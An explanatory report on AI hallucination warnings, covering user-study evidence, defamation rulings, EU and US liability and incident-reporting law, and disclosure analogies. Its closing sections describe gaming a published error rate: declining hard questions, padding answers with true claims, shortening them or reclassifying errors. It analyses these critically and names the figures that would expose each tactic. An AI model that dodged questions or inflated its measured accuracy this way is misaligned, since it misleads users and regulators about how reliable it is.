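Chatbots may still urge caution despite the decline. The count leaves out advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a reminder that the model isn't one. The researchers also used software connections to reach the models, rather than apps such as ChatGPT, which display their own notice. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

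The case for dropping the disclaimers is reasonable. They make answers longer and are the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong and every answer carries a warning, 95% of the warnings are false alarms. People may also stop noticing a message they see all the time, which psychologists call habituation. Developers have a commercial reason too, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people in the "I'm not sure" group were less inclined to use the system again.

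The case for keeping warnings is that people can mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's opinion, and a one-sentence warning has little downside. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a warning on every answer helped people find errors without making them doubt true answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. They also found that models that made more accurate diagnoses from images tended to include fewer disclaimers. Developers may think better models need fewer warnings, but users may be least prepared for an error when a model is usually right.

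I expect a disclaimer on every answer to lose some of its effect as people get used to it, but the experiments described here don't test this. Bo and colleagues say their reminder might stop working over time, and Todkar also discusses the problem, but neither study followed people long enough to find out.

OpenAI could test whether its notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes changes how people use it by hiding the notice from a random half of new users. It could then compare how often the two groups open a source after a medical answer, in their first week and again three months later. If 3% of people without the notice opened one, about 53,000 users in each group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 3.3%. However, people can open a source without finding an error in the answer.

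As a compromise, developers could warn users only when the model has low confidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A confidence signal with an AUC of 0.80 could flag roughly 23 of those 50, along with 95 right answers. About one warning in five would be justified, compared with one in 20 if every answer carried a warning, so people would have more reason to pay attention. But 27 wrong answers would carry no warning, and users might assume those answers were safe. For questions where a mistake could be serious, such as those about children's doses, a developer could show a warning regardless of the model's confidence.

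### Do people check, and what does it cost?

Most people don't seem to check AI's answers regularly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI's output without checking it. People may not report their own habits accurately, but experiments also suggest that many don't check. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 93% of people without the AI searched the internet for an answer, compared with 19% of those who saw its plain answers.

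When an AI expresses doubt about a particular answer, it prompts some people to check that answer. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported searching for themselves on 34% of the questions where the AI expressed doubt and 23% of those where it didn't. Links to sources can also help by making answers quicker to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers that come with sources, whereas an explanation alone can make them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

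Checking an AI's answers can use up the time it saved. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), regular users described treating every answer as wrong until they had verified it. One compared answers from several chatbots. Many gave up AI for particular tasks because checking was too much trouble. Employers can make the problem worse. Axios cites research from March 2026 that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

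Skipping a check can be sensible. It is worth making if:

chance of an error × loss it would prevent > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes two minutes and an undetected error would waste an hour. If one answer in 10 is wrong, checking saves six minutes on average and is clearly worthwhile. If one in 100 is wrong, it saves only 36 seconds, which is less than the check takes. When the answer is about a child's medicine, the possible harm is so much greater that reading the label makes sense even if only one answer in 10,000 is wrong. A general warning leaves users to judge for themselves whether an answer is worth checking.

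If this reasoning is right, people will check less as errors become rarer, and there is some evidence that they do. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI agents that write software. After seeing a failure, several participants checked later work more carefully, but the effect soon faded. They also checked less when they were short of time or the code was too long to inspect, although neither makes an error less likely.

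*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people also differed in how much they relied on a chatbot, regardless of how accurate it was or whether they had tools for checking it. Those who already trusted chatbots relied on it more, and a warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with it.

Less checking is unlikely to cancel out a large improvement in accuracy. If a third of users check answers now and catch every error, two thirds of errors get through. If everyone stopped checking, all of them would, an increase of half. But if the error rate also halved, a quarter fewer errors would get through than before.

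Checking less is more dangerous for people who now check nearly everything. A pharmacist who catches 95% of wrong answers lets through 5%, so if they stopped checking, 20 times as many would get through. To offset that, the model's error rate would have to fall to a twentieth of its current level.

### Why daily use may be different

Wrong answers were far more common in these experiments than they usually are in daily use. Half of the AI's answers were wrong in the study by Kim and colleagues, and two thirds were wrong in the study by Nahar and colleagues, compared with the 4.8% OpenAI reports for gpt-5-thinking. People are more likely to believe a warning when they keep seeing errors, and they can stay alert more easily for a dozen questions than for months.

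The experiments also drew attention to accuracy by asking people to rate it or paying them for correct answers. People normally use a chatbot to get something done, such as planning a trip or soothing a feverish child, and may not stop to ask whether the answer is true. Both differences suggest that general warnings work less well in daily use than in the laboratory.

Other differences point the opposite way. Participants had little to lose (the largest possible bonus in the experiment by Bo and colleagues was 26 cents), whereas a parent has a much stronger reason to be careful. Bo and colleagues also asked people not to consult other sources. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) adds that chatbot users can rephrase a question, ask for the reasoning or quickly look something up, whereas many older studies of computer advice only let people accept or reject one recommendation. But most people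 who had the AI in Kim and colleagues' study didn't search the internet, even though they were free to.

Most experiments also give everyone a ready-made answer to a set question, so they don't measure the mistakes people make when asking. Some participants in the Oxford-led experiment, for example, left out symptoms. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes might persuade a parent to check the dose it suggests for a child, but it wouldn't remind them to mention the child's weight.

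## What do courts and regulators make of a warning, and what must be reported to them?

A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in Georgia, but judges in Munich rejected Google's argument that everyone knows not to trust AI blindly. Courts have mostly asked what a particular reader saw and knew, so the same warning may protect a developer in one case and not in another. Regulators differ too, because some enforce a duty to inform people and others enforce a duty to be accurate. Reporting laws don't cover most wrong answers. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine and one user ends up in hospital, the developer may have to report it to the EU but wouldn't have to report it to California.

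### A reader who didn't believe ChatGPT

The Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, began in May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from an American think tank, recounts what happened. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint Riehl pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document, and it replied that it couldn't open links. After two more attempts it produced a summary anyway, which falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

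Riehl sat on the foundation's board and found the answer suspicious. Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

Riehl had seen several warnings. In a court filing, OpenAI quoted the notice below the text box, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and a similar one that appeared at login. OpenAI's terms of use also required users to verify ChatGPT's text and take responsibility for anything they published.

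Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, sets out three independent reasons, and the warnings played a different part in each:

| Why the claim failed | What the warnings did |
|---|---|
| A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact | Supported this finding, along with Riehl's experience and ChatGPT's own statements about what it couldn't read |
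| Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault | Helped to show that OpenAI had taken care |
| Walters had no damages he could recover | Nothing |

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert, whom Walters didn't try to rebut, testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about this answer.

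The general notice therefore mattered less than it appears from the result. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and his claim would have failed on that ground even if ChatGPT had carried no warning. Riehl had also received messages from ChatGPT that it couldn't open his link and that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the lawsuit, which gave him a reason to doubt this particular answer. A parent who asks about paracetamol usually sees only the general notice.

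AEI's article defends the outcome, arguing that it rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors, and gives journalists a reason to check what AI tells them. But a warning costs a developer almost nothing, while reducing errors is expensive. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is little left to litigate. A developer would then gain nothing more in court from making fewer mistakes. Goldman also doubts that the test of industry practice would constrain OpenAI, which is large enough to set the standard itself.

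Disbelief also works differently in defamation than in medicine. Riehl didn't believe the accusation, so he thought no less of Walters and there was no harm to compensate. A parent who only half-believes that a dose is correct may still give it. The experiments on warnings suggest that a general notice makes most people only slightly more careful, so a court would be wrong to assume that every reader had heeded it.

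Tedone questions whether disclaimers will carry as much legal weight as people come to trust AI more. A judge in 2023 could reasonably expect a journalist to know that ChatGPT made things up. That expectation becomes harder to defend if chatbots are nearly always right and people use them all day at work. Tedone adds that a claim like Walters's might also fail in England because claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation, and a statement read by one sceptical person is unlikely to cause any.

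### Google's warnings in Delaware and Minnesota

Fourteen months after the Georgia ruling, Google tried a similar defence in Delaware and failed, at least for now. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of rape and had a criminal record. He says it also invented sources for its claims. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the answers.

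In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused Google's request to accept the contents of its disclaimers without evidence. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention any warnings, and Google hadn't attached them, so the judge couldn't tell what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. The warnings therefore had no effect on the ruling, but the judge did not decide that warnings are worthless. Google can raise them again once both sides have gathered evidence, which is the stage at which Walters lost.

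Even then, Google may find them less useful than OpenAI did. Cason relied partly on Riehl's not having believed ChatGPT, but Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed a defamatory statement. Starbuck says he sent Google's legal department two letters about its AI's false statements before any of the 22 appeared. If that is true, Google can't easily say, as OpenAI could, that nobody at the company had any way of knowing. Starbuck also alleges that Google designed its AI to defame people like him, and Adams notes that Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood.

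Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI produced an answer stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe an AI that, by his own account, constantly lied about him. The objection is fair, and the figure is poor evidence. But at this early stage Adams had to consider only whether the figure was possible, and decided that it was. If the case continues, Starbuck may be able to obtain Google's own records, which would be much better evidence of how many people saw the answers and what warnings came with them.

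In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google over AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although no government had ever sued it.

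*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the latest ruling. In January, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling was about timing, so it doesn't show how the court will treat a warning.

The facts alleged are much worse for Google than those in *Walters* were for OpenAI. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive had explained that Google was wrong. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, though a court may accept only a small part of these figures. But if customers testify that they cancelled because of what they read, Google will struggle to show that nobody believed it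 and would have to argue instead that customers shouldn't have believed it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

This argument is weaker for a company that uses a chatbot to answer its own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

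In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, over a wrong answer from its chatbot (Rivers, 2024). No warning about AI mistakes came up in the case. The nearest equivalent was a link in the chatbot's answer to a page with the correct policy, where Air Canada argued Moffatt could have found the right information. Rivers ruled that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also suggested that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told people, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission".

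Air Canada expected Moffatt to do roughly what a notice to check important information tells users to do, but the ruling doesn't establish that such a notice would fail. Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and a clear warning beside the answer could have made it less so. The chatbot was also describing Air Canada's own fares, which customers can expect the airline to get right, but nobody can expect OpenAI to be an authority on every subject. The airline relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so Rivers never had to decide whether a well-drafted exclusion would have worked.

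### Judges in Munich reject common knowledge as a defence

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews. The case concerned two local publishers, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to their names, and searches that included the word returned a summary that wrongly linked the publishers to scams. The summary included a section on what readers could do about the supposed fraud, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first*. A search in February, after the publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, produced much the same answer.

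Google has long been able to argue that a search engine only points to what other people have published. The court decided that this summary was different because it combined material from several sources into an independent answer, with a structure none of them had.

Google also argued that readers could check the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that the court rejected this because the overview made sense on its own and gave readers no indication that it might be unreliable. So the judges refused to assume that the public has the kind of knowledge Riehl had. Their reasoning leaves open whether a prominent warning on the overview itself would have changed the result.

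The plaintiffs sought different remedies, which may explain some of the difference from the Georgia case. Walters wanted money for damage to his reputation, so it mattered what one reader had believed. The publishers wanted Google to stop repeating the claims, and a court ordering that has to consider everyone who might read them next. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google has said it will appeal, and the ruling isn't final.

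Earlier, in September 2025, a Hamburg court had ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about how the campaign group Campact is funded. Grok had posted the statement from its own account on X, and the court treated it as xAI's own. As in Munich, the company couldn't avoid responsibility by saying a machine wrote it.

### When software counts as a product

None of these cases involved a physical injury. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive will apply to injuries caused by products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive, which it replaces, covered software on its own.

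An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, which counted in its favour in Georgia, would therefore not be a defence in themselves. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one seems likely but the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove it.

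Warnings should also carry less weight. A court can consider a product's instructions and warnings, but according to the directive's preamble, they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also can't use its contract to exclude liability to an injured person. A clause in ChatGPT's terms that made users responsible for checking every answer would not protect OpenAI from a claim over a child's injury.

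It's less clear that a wrong dose would count as a defect. According to the same preamble, information is not a product, and the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old rules in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A woman who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court ruled that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

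OpenAI could argue that a dose from ChatGPT is information of the same kind. The parent's lawyer could answer that a newspaper only prints advice a person wrote, while ChatGPT generates the dose itself, so a wrong dose is a malfunction, like a false reading from a thermometer. The second argument seems stronger, especially if the developer promotes its chatbot for health questions, but courts will have to settle it.

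The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a user who lost money on wrong tax advice would have to rely on other laws.

### What regulators accept

Data protection authorities have taken the firmest position against relying on warnings. EU law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and ChatGPT sometimes gives false information about real people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in its *Report of the Work Undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) that OpenAI should tell users an answer might be biased or made up. But it concluded that this was "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

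The taskforce reasoned partly that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate whether or not they are. That is close to the Munich court's view and almost the opposite of Cason's. However, the taskforce's views were preliminary and don't bind the national authorities. They also apply only to personal data, so the accuracy duty covers a false accusation against a named person but not a wrong dose of paracetamol.

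In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company, warned users clearly enough about hallucinations. It closed the case around the turn of the year without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more immediate warnings, including in Italian.

The two outcomes are consistent because the authorities enforce different duties. A consumer authority checks whether people have the information they need to decide whether to use a product, and a notice can supply some of it. But a notice can't make a false statement about someone accurate, and accuracy is what a data protection authority checks. DeepSeek's commitments give a parent a better warning, but they don't change how often the dose is wrong or show how often that happens.

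Publishing an error rate can lead to legal trouble. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold AI software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals, at least four of which were giving the company patient data. Pieces settled in September 2024, denying that it had broken the law and paying no fine.

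Very low rates are hard to establish. To claim with 95% confidence that its true rate of severe hallucinations was below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. That assumes the people or software checking would catch every severe hallucination. If they missed half, Pieces would have needed about 600,000 summaries with none found. The word "severe" also lets a company leave out any error it considers minor, so even a correct rate could mislead a hospital about how carefully staff should read the summaries.

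The settlement lets Pieces keep publishing figures, but for five years the company must explain what any accuracy measure it advertises means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor check it. The same rule would be useful for the chatbot companies, since "hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning.

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI in medicine, hiring and education. Their developers will have to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy they used. The EU has postponed all the duties for high-risk systems, including this one. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. General chatbots like ChatGPT don't normally count as high-risk.

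### One hospital admission under four laws

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose, a user follows it and ends up in hospital. Four laws require AI or internet companies to report on serious risks or incidents, but only one of them is likely to cover this event:

| Law | What a company must report | One user in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health and other serious incidents | No, for a general chatbot |
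| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The same kinds of incident | Probably, if the developer finds out |
| EU Digital Services Act | Suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety; yearly risk assessments from the largest services | No |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mainly linked to catastrophic risk | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | No |

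The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm, including death or serious harm to health, even if only one person is affected. The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots because their answers can injure someone only if a person acts on them. A near miss doesn't count, so a developer needn't report a wrong dose that a parent spotted in time.

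Developers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. If a company sells a chatbot as a medical device, the chatbot could be high-risk, but the company would then report most injuries under the existing rules for medical devices.

The Act already places a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include the most powerful models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These developers must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which all three companies have signed, sets a limit of 15 days for serious harm to health and 10 for a death. The definition of a serious incident has no minimum number of victims, so on a plain reading developers should probably report serious harm to even one person, though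 a developer might object that this part of the Act is about dangers to society and that one wrong dose isn't a systemic risk.

The bigger obstacle is that the developer can report only what it learns about, and neither the family nor their doctor has much reason to tell it. If 500 people suffered serious losses and 1 in 50 families contacted the company, it would have 10 incidents to consider reporting and could obey the law without knowing about the other 490. The code asks companies to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and incident databases, but those miss most injuries at home. A company that asks its users what happened to them will have more to report than one that doesn't.

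The Digital Services Act requires an online service that hosts users' content to tell the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but an honest mistake about a medicine isn't a crime. Each year, services that the Commission has designated as having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search, must also assess the risks they pose to public health and people's wellbeing. If AI Overviews often gave wrong doses, Google should discuss that in its assessment, but it wouldn't have to mention any particular patient.

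California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a far higher threshold. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law lists four kinds of incident. Two involve death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it. The third is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

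Wrong doses wouldn't become reportable just because they harmed many people. If 500 people went to hospital after 500 separate conversations, each case would probably count as a separate incident. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only certain kinds of behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. It doesn't cover ordinary bad advice, however many people follow it.

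New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report. The legislature's original bill covered harm to at least 100 people, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. One hospital admission would fall well below either threshold. The high thresholds make sense because both states wrote their laws to give early warning of disasters. Regulators will need another source of information to learn whether chatbots are injuring people one at a time.

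### What the attorneys general asked for

In December 2025, more than 40 attorneys general of US states and territories asked for something closer to that in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter mainly responded to reports of chatbots encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, but it defined delusional outputs broadly enough to include false answers. Among other things, the attorneys general wanted independent audits, published procedures for responding to harmful answers, and direct notices to users who had received them.

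The last request resembles data breach rules, which require a company to tell customers if someone steals their information. If a model gave a wrong dose, OpenAI would have to search its records for everyone who had received the same mistake and warn them. This would help users far more than a general notice because it would identify the wrong answer. It could also reveal injuries, since some users would reply that they had already been harmed.

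The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to these changes by 16 January 2026. Their letter had no legal force of its own, though it said some of the outputs might already break state law. The companies didn't have to publish their replies, and the material they have published since then doesn't meet the request. For example, OpenAI's tests on user-flagged conversations help it judge the next model but don't warn anyone who received the original answer.

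## Is a general admission of error enough, and what would specific figures add?

A parent who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and who checks every medicine dose against the label, would gain little from a published error rate. A medicines regulator, or a pharmacy chain choosing between two chatbots, would gain much more, because a general warning that is the same for every product and every answer gives them nothing to compare. But publishing figures can do harm. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, many surgeons reported accepting only healthier patients.

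### The case for a general notice

Developers rely on general notices that answers may be wrong more than they argue for them. AEI's defence of the Georgia defamation ruling comes closest to making that argument, but a stronger one is possible, using some points made by people who favour more measurement.

A single error rate can't suit every use, because an average over questions about recipes, tax returns and medicines may be wrong for all three. Phillip Leslie, an economist who studied restaurant hygiene grades, had a similar worry about grading health insurers. He thought a standard rating would mean different things to a customer who wants the cheapest plan and one who wants the best care at any price (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

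Error rates also go out of date. OpenAI released or updated its models at least five times between April and September 2026. An error rate that took three months to produce would often apply to a model that most people had stopped using.

A low rate might also make people careless, as a high stated accuracy did in the experiments by Yin and colleagues.

The best argument that a general admission is enough is that people should check anything important anyway, and a figure that wouldn't change their decision has no practical value. For example, reading the label on a medicine bottle takes a few seconds, so a parent should do it whether ChatGPT gets 1% or 8% of children's doses wrong.

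That argument holds only if checking is cheap, and often it isn't. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about a legal deadline, a lawyer would charge $200 to confirm the answer, and missing the deadline would cost $5,000. Paying the lawyer makes sense only if the chatbot is wrong more than 4% of the time (200 ÷ 5,000). The tenant should therefore pay if the error rate is 20% but not if it is 1%, and can't tell from a general notice which figure is closer to the truth.

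### What the notice leaves out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are the clearest opponents of relying on a disclaimer. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, they list basic questions that nobody outside the companies could answer, such as how many people had used chatbots to diagnose themselves and how often the answers were wrong. They acknowledge that ChatGPT had a disclaimer. But OpenAI had also promoted its models' results on medical and legal exams, and the chatbot was often useful for medical and legal questions, so people were going to ask them regardless.

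They add that a warning to users doesn't protect anyone else. If a chatbot falsely accuses a professor of harassment, the professor depends on every reader being careful.

A general warning that an AI can make mistakes is the same for every answer, so users have to check everything or guess which answers need checking. A hospital comparing two products finds much the same warning on both, which doesn't help it choose. A regulator can't tell from the warning whether most mistakes are about low-risk subjects like football or high-risk ones like insulin.

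A general notice gives developers less reason to improve. A company that halves its error rate still has to display the same notice, and its customers may never find out about the improvement. Similarly, if every restaurant had to post a warning that food can make people ill, the owner of a clean kitchen would gain nothing from it.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County required a more specific disclosure from its restaurants. It had inspected them for many years without making them display the results. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three consecutive evenings, and a month later the county voted to require a grade card in each restaurant's window. Inspectors began issuing the cards in January 1998.

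In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county made hygiene grade cards compulsory at different times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had to display a grade with restaurants that could choose. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had no connection with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

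Later evidence casts serious doubt on the 20% figure that made the study famous. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

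In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that hospital admissions fell compared with central and northern California, but report no significant fall compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the end of an outbreak is a simpler explanation.

The dispute also weakens the finding about inspection scores, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine. Scores could have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors scored more generously once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie used the fall in hospital admissions to rule out more generous scoring. Without that evidence, their study still shows that customers responded to the grades, but not that fewer of them fell ill.

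A published AI error rate would have the same weakness. If OpenAI's rate dropped from 4% to 2%, the model might have improved, or the grader might have become more lenient. A count of injuries could help show which had happened, as the hospital records were supposed to do in Los Angeles.

The grades became a test case in a wider argument about disclosure. Ho and colleagues write that Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil made them the model for "targeted transparency", because a grade is simple and people see it when deciding where to eat. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandatory disclosure a "spectacular failure", and generally argue that people face far more disclosures than they can read or use. They also once treated the grades as a good example of simplification, though they later questioned the 20% figure.

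Both of the main AI disclosures fall short of these standards. ChatGPT's notice is short and appears where people need it, but it doesn't help them choose between answers or products. OpenAI's system cards contain figures, but someone with an urgent question, such as a parent whose child has a fever, won't open one.

A later experiment with restaurants suggests a way to combine the two. Researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added an alert only to the pages of restaurants with poor scores, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. A chatbot could likewise show a specific warning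 only for the kinds of question it often gets wrong.

Restaurants are an easier case than chatbots, though, because nearly all diners want a clean kitchen, while chatbot users want many different things. County inspectors also awarded the restaurant grades, whereas AI developers mostly grade themselves. The grade cards cost almost nothing to print, but the independent inspections behind them are expensive, and the county carried out about 75,000 in 2003.

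The Los Angeles cards do help to answer the worry about dates. Inspectors visited each restaurant only about twice a year, and a kitchen can change in a day, yet customers still used the grades. An old figure can be useful if readers know its date and the product hasn't changed too much since. For a chatbot, the developer would have to name the model as well as the date.

### Surgeons and their sickest patients

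New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been according to their records. A surgeon who could see that a patient was frailer than the records suggested therefore had a reason to refuse to operate.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether surgeons did refuse patients. It used records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. The study covered everyone admitted with a heart attack, about 1.77 million cases, as well as those who had surgery. Including all heart attack patients mattered because surgeons can affect who has surgery but not who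 has a heart attack.

The report cards changed who had surgery. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, with all of the increase among healthier patients. Sicker patients, those who had been in hospital during the previous year, were no more likely to have a bypass and were less likely to have the main alternative, a procedure to widen the artery. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was less clear.

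One benefit was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. But hospital spending rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

Anyone who looked only at the published figures would have concluded the opposite, because death rates fell among patients who had surgery. Earlier researchers had studied only those patients and credited the report cards with dramatically improving care.

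An AI developer could produce the same illusion by having its model decline difficult questions. Suppose people ask 1,000 health questions. The model gets 2% of the 800 easy ones wrong and 20% of the 200 hard ones:

| | Answers | Wrong answers | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers everything | 1,000 | 16 + 40 = 56 | 5.6% |
| The model declines 150 hard questions | 850 | 16 + 10 = 26 | 3.1% |

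The error rate falls by almost half, although the model is no more accurate on either kind of question. Of the 150 people it doesn't answer, 30 avoid a wrong answer and 120 miss out on a right one. These people are probably better off if they call a pharmacist instead, but may not be if they guess.

### Other ways to lower an error rate

Developers could also lower a published rate by changing the answers or the test. For example, if a model makes ten claims and one of them, a drug dose, is wrong, its claim-level error rate is 10%. Adding ten obvious, true statements reduces that to 5%, but the reader still receives the wrong dose. Padding doesn't lower the response-level rate, which is the share of answers containing any error, but shortening the answers can.

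| What a developer could do | Rate that would fall | Figure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Decline hard questions | Both rates | Share of questions declined, by type |
| Add obvious true claims | Claim-level | Share of answers with an error |
| Shorten answers | Response-level | Share of answers that omit a vital warning |
| Class more errors as minor | Major errors only | Share of answers with any error |
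| Test a slower, more accurate setting | Both rates | The setting tested and its share of real use |

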